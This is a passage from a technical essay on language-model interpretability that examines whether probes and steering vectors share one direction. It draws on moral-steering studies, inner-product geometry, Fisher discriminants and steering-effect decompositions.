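A better test of specificity uses a vector that runs from authority to care, and a different questionnaire. Subtracting the model's average rating first ensures that general agreeableness can't produce the result. Psychologists' theories predict which values should rise and which should fall. The models moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 cases, where chance would give about half. Some of the 84 cases are averages of others, so there are fewer independent successes than these numbers suggest. On a question about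 political views, only four of the 14 models moved as predicted.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo-2 7B. Removing a moral foundation's direction degraded text about that foundation more than text about the others, and adding it shifted the text toward the foundation in proportion to the steering strength. The paper calls these checks preliminary because they included no random vectors for comparison, so they can't rule out a general effect of interfering with any stable direction.

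A vector can be correctly labelled as moral and still change a model's judgements mainly through a general effect, such as adding a negative tone. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) added a vector for moral content in 14 models and compared its effects on moral, normative and descriptive material. The vector raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points on prompts to classify the material. On prompts to judge it, the same vector lowered the models' evaluations of all three kinds, and not consistently more for the moral kind.

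Yu and colleagues' results make one version of the by-product explanation less likely. If their vectors had captured only the phrasing of the scenes, they should not have shifted answers on a separate questionnaire in an orderly way. But the study hardly tests whether the same state also motivates. A questionnaire answer reports an evaluation, so changing a state that only represents would be enough to change the answer, even in a system with no motives.

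### An actor's moral history

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) measured how models choose between actions. Their prompts tell the model to act as a character, such as Alex, mention one thing Alex did last week, and then describe an unrelated decision. In one prompt, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all of it, half or nothing. The past deed is good, neutral or bad, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. They rotated the letters that label the options so that a bias toward the letter A would not be mistaken for generosity. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

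The deed affected the choice even though it has no bearing on the refund. Compared with a neutral deed, a good one raised the probability of the most moral option by 9.7 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B. The increase was clearly above zero in five of the eight models. Bad deeds had smaller effects, which were not clearly different from zero in any model.

For each model, they then computed a vector by subtracting the average activation after neutral deeds from the average after good ones. On new examples, the score along this vector separated good from neutral histories with an AUROC between 0.585 and 0.936. They added or subtracted the vector, scaled to 10% of the activation's typical length, at every token of prompts with a neutral history. Adding it raised the probability of the moral option by up to 17.1 points (in Gemma 2 2B), and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points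 (in Gemma 2 9B). The shift was clearly in the intended direction for 14 of the 16 combinations of model and sign.

La Cava and Tagarelli used a control that is more informative than a random vector. They built a second vector from pleasant events unrelated to morality and injected it at the same place and strength. If the moral vector worked by making the model more positive in general, the pleasant vector should have worked as well. The moral vector had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons of probability and 15 of 16 comparisons of log odds. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the moral vector, because they chose the layer partly by how far the moral vector beat the pleasant one on a validation set. They tested how random vectors affected the model's general abilities, but not whether those vectors shifted its choices.

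With that reservation, the control makes it less likely that the vector changes choices simply by adding good feeling. The vector could still work in some other way that the model doesn't normally use, and the size of the effects gives some reason to suspect this. In Gemma 2 2B, a good deed in the prompt raised the moral option's probability by 3.2 percentage points, while the vector raised it by 17.1. Steering had a larger effect than the prompt in seven of the eight models. It may just act more strongly through the same mechanism, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it uses a different one.

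The inference is hardest to defend for OLMo 2 7B. The model's activations distinguish good histories from neutral ones with an AUROC of 0.68, and adding the vector at a suitable strength raises the moral option's probability by 5.2 points. Yet replacing a neutral deed in the prompt with a good one raises it by only 0.9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. So the vector both reads and steers, but the history it reads has little detectable effect on the choice. This is close to what Explanation 4 describes, although comparing good deeds with bad ones shows a small effect of 2.4 points.

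Where the natural effect is clear, the state's content fits a besire better than Gilg and colleagues' preferences do. "Alex did something good last week" can be true or false, and the vector that reads it also pushes the model toward returning the money. This could be a besire, since Holton points out that a besire's two roles can concern different things. A Humean has a simpler account, in which the state amounts to a belief that Alex is decent and the instruction to act as Alex functions as a desire. On that account, a stranger's good deed should make no difference. When La Cava and Tagarelli attributed the deed to a stranger, the effect became clearly smaller in four of the eight models, as the Humean would expect, but in three models the deed still made Alex's choice more moral.

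## Does it make sense to call a probe and a steering vector the same direction?

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma with a probe's weights, while Yu and colleagues, like La Cava and Tagarelli, scored text with mean differences. Such reuse is arithmetically possible because the arrays have the same length. But a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, and whether they point the same way depends on a choice that experimenters rarely state.

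### Steps and slopes

A steering vector is a displacement, like a walk up a hill. A probe turns activations into scores, as the hill's slope turns distance walked into height gained. Someone who walks 2 kilometres up a hill that rises 50 metres per kilometre climbs 100 metres. If the distance is measured in metres instead, the number for the walk rises from 2 to 2,000 and the number for the slope falls from 50 to 0.05, but the climb is still 100 metres.

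Activations can change units too. Suppose a programmer rewrites a model so that each activation h at some layer becomes h' = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjusts the later computation so that the outputs stay the same. A displacement v then becomes Av. To give every activation the same score as before, a probe w must become A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transposed inverse of A.

Let v and w both be (1, 1), and let A multiply an activation's first number by 10 and its second by 0.1. Then

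v' = (10, 0.1) and w' = (0.1, 10).

The activation (3, 4) used to score 7. It is now (30, 0.4), and its score is 0.1 × 30 + 10 × 0.4 = 7. Every other activation keeps its score too, but the two arrays no longer look alike. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two arrays divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here it has fallen from 1 to

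2 / 100.01 ≈ 0.02.

The dot product w·v is 2 both before and after the change of coordinates. It measures how much one unit of steering raises the probe's score, which is a fact about the model that, unlike the cosine, doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

In a copy of Gemma rewritten like this, Gilg and colleagues would have needed one array to read preferences and a quite different one to steer them, but every score and every choice would have been the same. The score would still predict choices and the push would still change them, so the coordinates affect only whether a single array does both. A functional role consists of causes and effects, and rewriting the model changes neither, so the fact that two arrays are the same can't by itself be evidence that one state has two roles.

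### Why no general conversion exists

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, proved that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors respects every change of coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. A rule respects a change of coordinates if converting the probe and then changing coordinates gives the same vector as doing these in the opposite order.

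A two-dimensional example shows why. The probe (1, 0) reads an activation's first number and ignores the second, so it stays the same if we double the second number everywhere or add the first number to the second. A rule for matching probes to steering vectors that is consistent with both changes would therefore have to give this probe a steering vector that also stays the same under both. Doubling the second number alters any vector whose second entry isn't zero, and adding the first number to the second alters any vector whose first entry isn't zero, so the only steering vector the rule could give is (0, 0).

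An inner product can convert a steering vector into a probe. Every inner product has the form xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric positive-definite matrix, meaning that xᵀMx > 0 for every nonzero x. It pairs a steering vector v with the probe w = Mv, which scores an activation by its inner product with v. The ordinary Euclidean inner product uses the identity matrix, M = I, so it pairs each array with itself. Calling a probe w and a steering vector v the same direction therefore means that w is a positive multiple of Mv for a particular choice of M, and that choice is easy to overlook when M = I.

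If M stays fixed, the pairing survives only changes of coordinates that preserve the lengths M defines. For Euclidean lengths, these are rotations and reflections. Yao and colleagues show that when only direction matters, the pairing also survives scaling every coordinate by the same factor. If M changes along with the coordinates, into A^(−T)MA^(−1), the pairing survives any invertible linear change of coordinates A. Which changes the pairing survives therefore depends on where M comes from.

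One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that any more general claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) gives some idea of how stable it is across models by comparing how ten independently trained models ranked pairs of texts from near to far. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.62 when based on distances between mid-layer activations, and 0.88 when based on distances between next-token predictions. These models differ in design as well as in training, so the lower figure doesn't show what would happen if Google trained Gemma twice. It does suggest that activation distances are more specific to the individual model than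 its behaviour is.

### An inner product based on meaning

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive an M from what the directions mean. They work with the model's final activation λ, which determines the prediction. Every token y has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the model gives the token a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Each unembedding vector therefore acts as a probe, because it turns λ into a score.

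A concept, in their sense, is anything that can change on its own, such as male ⇒ female. Pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen", define it. If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point one way, that shared direction is the concept's measurement representation. When the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are proportional to the dot product of λ with that direction.

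The intervention representation comes from contexts instead of words. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" produce different λs. If the displacement from the first to the second changes the odds of the target concept and of nothing that can vary independently of it, then adding it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without, for instance, making the answer more French.

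Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable, because English and French each have a word for a king and a word for a queen. English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes the probes of separable concepts perpendicular, and this requirement is enough to link a concept's probe to its steering vector. If N is the inner product's matrix, w is the gender probe, and z is the probe of any concept separable from gender, then zᵀNw = 0, so adding Nw doesn't change that concept's score. Adding Nw also raises the gender score, because wᵀNw is positive. The gender steering vector v must have both properties, and if there are enough separable concepts, only one direction has them, so v = Nw.

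To estimate N, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, whether a randomly chosen word is French is nearly unrelated to whether it refers to a man or a woman. They can then use the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, N = Cov(γ)^(−1), so M = Cov(γ) in the pairing w = Mv.

The requirement doesn't determine N completely. In d dimensions it leaves d free numbers, roughly one length for each concept, and Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing them. The choice of lengths doesn't affect the steering direction for a single separable concept, but it does change the steering direction for a probe that mixes several of them. A preference for one task over another could easily be such a mixture.

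They tested the estimate on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical or lexical. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up much better than differences between random words; the exception was thing ⇒ part. A French ⇒ Spanish direction computed only from single words separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. When they added the converted gender vector to contexts such as "Long live the", "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but the capitalised "King" did not. When they added enough of the vector, "king" dropped out of the five most likely next words. In these cases an array computed as a probe, once converted, also worked as a fairly clean steering vector.

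### What critics found

Later work has weakened the best-known evidence for the causal inner product, which is that separable concepts come out nearly perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis from a follow-up paper that uses the same estimate of the inner product, but chose concepts that should not show this pattern. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories also showed the pattern, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", as did random unembedding vectors from an untrained model.

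The reason is partly that measuring angles with the inverse covariance is the same as whitening the vectors and then measuring ordinary angles. Whitening rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its unembedding vectors exactly perpendicular. Real models have fewer dimensions, but random directions in a space of d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, so they are nearly perpendicular when d is in the thousands. A commenter on the article pointed out that the nonsense categories would produce some of the published plots by construction, since the axes are averages that include the plotted words. This is a fair complaint about the plots, and it also applies to the original ones.

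This criticism weakens the claim that the geometry reflects which concepts are separable. It affects the steering results less, because a conversion that leaves nearly every other concept unchanged is useful whatever the reason. But it makes those results easier to explain without assuming that the estimate captures anything about meaning.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, raise another, simpler problem. A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, no inner product can make them all perpendicular, so there is no causal inner product to estimate.

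For preferences and moral judgements, the theory's scope matters more than either objection. The theory requires concepts that single words can express, and Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. Its proofs also cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, whereas Gilg and colleagues' steering works best at layer 23 of Gemma, well before the end.

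### Some inner product nearly always works

Given a probe w and a steering vector v, a researcher can almost always find an inner product that makes them match, because a positive-definite matrix M with Mv = w exists exactly when w·v > 0.

One half of the proof is that if Mv = w, then w·v = vᵀMv, which is the squared length of v under M and so must be positive.

For the other half, suppose w·v > 0 and let

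M = wwᵀ/(w·v) + P,

where P is the matrix that removes a vector's component along v and keeps the rest. Since Pv = 0,

Mv = w(w·v)/(w·v) + 0 = w.

M is symmetric, so it remains to check that it gives every nonzero vector x a positive squared length. That squared length is

xᵀMx = (w·x)²/(w·v) + |Px|².

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both are zero. If |Px|² is zero, x is a multiple of v, say cv. Then w·x = c(w·v), which is zero only if c is zero.

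The two arrays can be almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense. For example, v = (1, 0) and w = (0.01, 1) are more than 89 degrees apart. The recipe gives a matrix with rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 101), and under the inner product this matrix defines, v and w match perfectly.

The condition w·v > 0 means only that adding v raises the probe's score. Half of all random vectors do that, and the other half do it once their sign is flipped. So saying that some inner product makes the probe and the steering vector the same direction adds nothing to saying that steering raises the score. An experimenter who chooses M after seeing w and v learns nothing about the model by doing so.

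The claim that a single M matches several probes with their steering vectors is much stronger and, unlike a match for one pair, could turn out false. If w₁ = Mv₁ and w₂ = Mv₂, then w₁·v₂ = w₂·v₁ because M is symmetric. Adding v₂ must therefore raise the first probe's score by exactly as much as adding v₁ raises the second's. Gemma's preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, so one could fit a separate probe and steering vector for truth and check whether these two effects are equal. With only two pairs, rescaling the vectors can often make unequal effects equal, but with three or more pairs, no rescaling will work in general.

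### Four independent choices

We therefore need a reason for choosing M other than that it makes the probe and the steering vector match. The table compares four candidates for M, including the causal estimate. Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction on ordinary text.

| Inner product | M, where w = Mv | Steering vector for probe w | Which steps count as large |
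|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | I | w | those that change the activation's numbers a lot |
| Inverse covariance | Σ^(−1) | Σw | those that are unusual beside the activations' natural variation |
| Causal (estimated) | Cov(γ) | Cov(γ)^(−1)w | those that shift the scores of different tokens by very different amounts |
| Pulled-back output metric | G = JᵀFJ | G^(−1)w, if G has an inverse | those that change the model's prediction a lot |

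These can give very different steering vectors. Suppose w = (1, 1), the activations have a variance of 100 in their first number and 1 in their second, and the prediction is also more sensitive to the first number, so G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The Euclidean choice gives the steering vector (1, 1). The inverse covariance gives (100, 1), because large steps in the first number are normal for this model. The output metric gives (0.01, 1), because steps in the first number disturb the prediction more. The last two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

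The inverse covariance is appealing because, when two classes of activations have the same covariance, it maps the difference between their means to the probe that best separates them. But this is true of any two such classes, so finding this relationship in a model is not evidence that one state plays two roles.

The pulled-back output metric needs more explanation. It measures a step at some layer by how much the step changes the model's next-token probabilities. A small step δ moves the final activation by about Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, records how strongly each final number responds to each number at the earlier layer. F is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The change in the prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities, is then approximately

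½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀFJ.

The approximation is very accurate for small steps. Picozzi compared it with the measured change in 99 cases across 11 models, and the median ratio between the two was 1.000.

At the last layer J is the identity, so G equals F, and this is the same formula as the causal estimate with different weights. Cov(γ) weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while F gives the most weight to likely tokens. Three of the four people who did the output-metric work at that layer had also proposed the causal inner product. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), by Park, Nief and colleagues, calls adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch", valid only if the geometry is Euclidean. It proposes dual steering instead, which adds the probe to the average unembedding vector under the current prediction and then finds the activation that would produce the new average.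 For a small push this amounts to v = F^(−1)w. The paper proves that, among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one that changes the prediction least. When Park, Nief and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains", ordinary steering shifted some probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it mostly from one verb form to the other.

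In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method to earlier layers, where G is far from Euclidean. In GPT-2 Small, its eigenvalues, which measure sensitivity in different directions, span more than six orders of magnitude, so most steps hardly affect the next token and a few affect it a great deal. They then steered three verb endings, first with G and then with the identity matrix (the Euclidean version), keeping everything else the same. When the two versions were equally successful on the target, the Euclidean one disturbed other words more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.

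These results make G a good choice for steering with few side effects, but they don't show that it is the right choice for deciding whether a model has a dual-role state. If a probe and a steering vector match under G, the steering vector is the least disruptive way to raise the probe's score. But the change that raises that score when the model processes ordinary text may be quite disruptive, for example if a change in preference normally changes many other things.

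G also isn't quite an inner product, because it gives zero length to steps that don't change the prediction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour, and that behaviour alone can't show which of them the model represents. To get a single answer, Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, which reintroduces a Euclidean assumption. Picozzi recovered the original steering direction almost exactly when he converted this added term along with the coordinates, but the direction changed substantially when he reset the term to the identity matrix. Because G depends on the current activation, a probe and a steering vector could match on one prompt and not on the next, unless researchers average G over many prompts, as Picozzi does for reusable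 vectors.

No candidate geometry has proved best at everything, and one that works in one model may not work in another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether geometry can predict the side effects of steering, and found that whitening changed the table of similarities by more than 80% of its size in Gemma-3-4B. Removing the largest shared component destroyed the predictive signal in Qwen2.5-7B but strengthened it in Gemma-3-12B.

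### Does normalisation favour the Euclidean choice?

Defenders of plain cosine similarity have a good reply, since transformers themselves compute Euclidean length. Most current models apply RMSNorm before each block reads the residual stream. RMSNorm divides the activation by its Euclidean length (up to a constant), then multiplies each number by a learned gain. The rewriting by A at the start of this section ignored that step.

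Normalisation does block that rewriting. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so RMSNorm shrinks them equally. Multiplying by A turns them into (30, 0.4) and (40, 0.3), with lengths of about 30 and 40. If we normalise these and then undo A, the first is about one-sixth as large as it should be and the second about one-eighth, so no fixed change to the later weights can correct both. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves lengths. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that normalising and rotating can be done in either order, which isn't true of invertible matrices in general. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *QuaRot*. They merge the gains into neighbouring weights and then rotate a model's whole residual stream, which leaves its output unchanged.

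If a rewritten model has to remain a transformer of the same design, the possible changes of coordinates in its residual stream are essentially rotations and reflections, which preserve every cosine. Gemma 3 uses RMSNorm, so it makes sense to say that a probe and a steering vector in its residual stream have the same Euclidean direction, and that statement is about the model rather than the choice of coordinates. Up to scale, the Euclidean inner product is also the only fixed one that every rotation preserves.

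Two details of the architecture qualify this. Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of an activation's numbers before rescaling. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), so arbitrary rotations no longer work unless someone first rewrites the model in RMSNorm form. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains stay where they are, the only exact symmetries of an RMSNorm model are reordering the numbers and flipping their signs. This far smaller set of symmetries still singles out the Euclidean inner product among fixed inner products, because sign flips rule out any interaction between different numbers and reordering forces them all to count equally.

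The weak point of the reply is the word "fixed". Σ, Cov(γ) and G come from the trained model and rotate along with it, so rotations preserve the pairings they define just as well. Normalisation shows that Euclidean angles are well defined, but what the model has learned may still favour pairing a probe with a steering vector that has different numbers.

Experiments give the Euclidean side limited support. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, usually detect each feature with a dot product, which grows with the activation's length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaced the dot product with a scaled cosine and found single features that matched known properties of the text substantially better, with equally accurate reconstructions. This is good evidence that later layers mostly ignore an activation's length, as the normalisation argument predicts.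 But both versions measure angles in the Euclidean way, so the comparison only tests whether using length helps.

Wang and colleagues' comparison is a more direct test, because Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B both use RMSNorm. If normalisation made Euclidean geometry the right way to measure a step's effect, replacing G with the identity matrix should have worsened the results only slightly in these models. At the early and middle layers, it worsened them more than in GPT-2 Small, which uses LayerNorm. The models also differ in size, so the type of normalisation may not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also score each method by its effect on the prediction, which is close to what G is built to minimise. Still, their comparison shows that two steps of equal Euclidean length can have very different effects even when every block normalises its input.

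The reply also applies only to the residual stream. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector from one token and a key vector from another. In the basic design, one can multiply every query by any invertible matrix and every key by its transposed inverse without changing any of these dot products. Under such a change, a steering vector and a probe also transform in opposite ways, one by the matrix and the other by its transposed inverse, and Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product stays the same under all such changes. The rotary position encoding in many current models allows fewer of them, but still enough to alter cosines. The architecture therefore gives no reason to think that a high cosine between a probe and a steering vector inside an attention head means anything.

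## Why do the best reading and writing directions differ?

Even when angles are measured in the ordinary Euclidean way, the direction that best detects a property often differs from the direction that best changes behaviour, sometimes by more than 80 degrees. Some of this difference is statistical and would appear even if a single state did both jobs. The rest depends on how later layers use an activation.

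### Why the best probe leaves the mean difference

A model's activations can be grouped into two classes, such as those for tasks it chooses and those for tasks it declines. The difference between the class means is Δμ. Activations also vary within each class, and the covariance matrix Σ describes this variation, which we assume is the same for both classes.

A probe w puts the two average scores w·Δμ apart, and its scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the distance large compared with the spread, so it maximises

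d' = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

Doubling w doubles both the distance and the spread, so we can fix the distance at 1 and look for the w with the smallest variance. At the minimum, no small change to w that keeps the distance at 1 can lower the variance, which is true only if Σw is a multiple of Δμ. Up to scale, the best probe is therefore

w = Σ^(-1)Δμ.

Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant. If both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, no other score has a higher AUROC. The discriminant's AUROC is then Φ(d'/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

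Now suppose that activations hold two numbers and that the classes differ only in the first, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class both numbers have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then

Σ^(-1)Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19,

so the best probe is proportional to (1, −0.9). It points about 42 degrees away from Δμ.

If we use Δμ itself as the probe, the average scores are 1 apart and the standard deviation is also 1, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. With (1, −0.9) the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to

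1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19,

and the AUROC rises to about 0.95. The second number contains no information about the class, but it reveals most of the noise in the first. In the same way, someone who weighs a cat by standing on the scales with it has to subtract their own weight, although their own weight says nothing about the cat.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when decoding brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal appears across the sensors. In one of their examples, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), but the best filter is (1, −1), which gives both sensors weights of equal size to cancel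 the heartbeat. A surgeon who read the filter as a map of where a brain function lies could cut in the wrong place. In another example, the best filter gives the sensor with no signal twice as much weight as the only sensor that has it.

Haufe and colleagues turn a single filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the two-number example, if the classes are equally common, this covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying the probe (1, −0.9) by it gives (0.44, 0), which points along Δμ again. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a version of this method for several filters to work out which areas of the cortex contributed to its decoder.

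*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction between filters and patterns to concept vectors in neural networks. In artificial data with a known concept direction, changing the irrelevant variation turned the filter away from that direction, while the pattern still recovered it. Filters also varied with the random seed and with how strongly the fitting method penalised large weights, especially when there was little data. Estimation error may therefore explain part of any measured gap between a probe and a steering vector.

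A steering vector is meant to change an activation the way a change in the property would, so it should resemble a pattern. Adding the filter (1, −0.9) raises the first number and lowers the second, even though the two usually rise and fall together on ordinary inputs.

### One state can produce two directions

The two-number example could describe a single state that plays both roles. Suppose one internal variable is 1 when the model evaluates a task favourably and 0 otherwise. It adds (1, 0) to the activation, unrelated processes add correlated noise to both numbers, and later layers make the model choose the task when the first number is high. The same state then tracks the evaluation and causes the choice, yet the best probe is (1, −0.9) and the natural steering vector is (1, 0).

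The angle between the best probe and Δμ grows to about 84 degrees if the second number varies only a tenth as much, with the same correlation. The probe is then proportional to (1, −9), and its AUROC is still 0.95. One state playing both roles can therefore have nearly perpendicular reading and writing directions. Two separate states can produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show whether there is one state or two.

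Converting the probe into a pattern first makes its comparison with a steering vector fairer. The exception is when the steering vector is the mean difference, because the converted Fisher discriminant matches it by construction, so the match is uninformative. A steering vector found another way, such as by training it to change choices, could fail to match.

Which vector steers better depends on the later layers, so it can't be derived from the algebra alone and has to be measured. In the example, later layers used only the first number. If they instead computed the score with weights (1, −0.9), as a good probe does to cancel the noise, a push of length one along the probe would raise that score by about 1.35, while a push of the same length along Δμ would raise it by 1.

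### Measuring between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker recount two early comparisons of vectors for truthfulness, by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2023 and by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in 2024. Both found that the mean difference can steer a model better than a trained probe.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Probes and mean differences detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. For steering, another language model rated the generated text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Mean differences scored higher than probes, at 0.239 against 0.098, but both scored far below prompting, at 0.894.

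Wu and colleagues also trained vectors for detection and steering together. These detected almost as well as the other two, at 0.938, and scored 0.543 for steering. One vector can evidently do both jobs reasonably well, but fitting a vector for detection alone doesn't reliably produce one that does. Because the training rewarded both jobs, this result isn't evidence that the model already had a state with both roles.

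These comparisons tested a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole family running from one end to the other:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)^(-1)Δμ.

With λ at zero this is the Fisher discriminant, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. In the two-number example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.45), about 24 degrees from Δμ. In practice λ must be positive, because there are fewer examples than the thousands of activation dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. Many fitting methods penalise large weights, which has much the same effect. A heavily penalised probe may therefore be close to a mean difference, which could partly explain why some probes, such as Gilg and colleagues' preference probe, steer well.

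Sadeghi and Becker allowed every direction the same amount of side effects on neutral sentences. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the model toward the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions. This criterion is lenient because it also accepts cases where the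 two coincide, but in all six main comparisons the two ranges were clearly separate.

The exact best point for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. When reading and steering used the same texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, using the same texts made the direction at λ = τ steer 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become weak. Reading with the probe and steering with the mean difference is therefore only a decent rule of thumb.

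The assumption that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ explains most of the steering results. Under this assumption, a direction that leans away from Δμ wastes some of its push. Directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the budget let them push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, too little to make up for the loss. Predictions from this assumption correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in all six cases. A single state that displaces activations along one line would produce this pattern, but so could two states that usually occur together.

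### Carrying directions between models

If two models share a concept, its probe and steering vector should transfer between them. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models on neutral text. They transferred probes and steering vectors by separate rules, because the two transform differently under a linear map. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred steering vector, computed as a mean difference, kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own vector, and in 11 of 12 cases it kept a smaller share than the probe did.

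This hints that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. All 12 come from the same three models, so they are far from independent. An AUROC close to its maximum also hides losses in reading. The maps fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering.

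### The same push in different contexts

The size of the gap also varies with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker computed a vector for "unknown", which separates questions a model can't answer from questions it can. In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the probe and steering with the mean difference made the model say it didn't know at about the same rate. Most of the "unknown" examples were questions the model already declined to answer, so the vector partly detected the behaviour it was supposed to produce.

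Steering toward "unknown" along the mean difference made the model abstain 18 to 44 percentage points more often when its wrong answer varied from one sample to the next, but only 2 to 5 points more often when it kept giving the same wrong answer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) offers a way to understand differences like this.

They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by q, the total probability of next tokens associated with it. A small push changes every token's score, and the resulting change in q is approximately

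capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Capacity is the standard deviation of the tokens' score changes, weighted by token probability, which equals the length of the push under the pulled-back output metric. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which depends only on the context. Alignment is the correlation between a token's score change and whether it is one of the concept's tokens.

Low responsiveness alone can make a good vector seem ineffective. Responsiveness is 0.5 when the concept's tokens already have a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 when their probability is 0.0001, so a push with the same capacity and alignment has one-fiftieth of the effect. Larger pushes show a similar limit. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had already been in the top 2.5%.

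The experiments covered 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and these directions changed with the context. Mean differences had about 26% more capacity than probes. The steering effect was 84% smaller in the quarter of cases with the lowest capacity than in the quarter with the highest, and the same comparison for responsiveness showed a 95% drop. When alignment was low, the vector could even suppress its concept.

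One of their examples shows why position matters. The prompt says that Box A is blue and Box B is green, then asks for a box's color. Adding a "green" vector at the end of the prompt has high capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. Adding it at the earlier word "green" has less than a third of the capacity but an alignment of 0.88, and it raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much.

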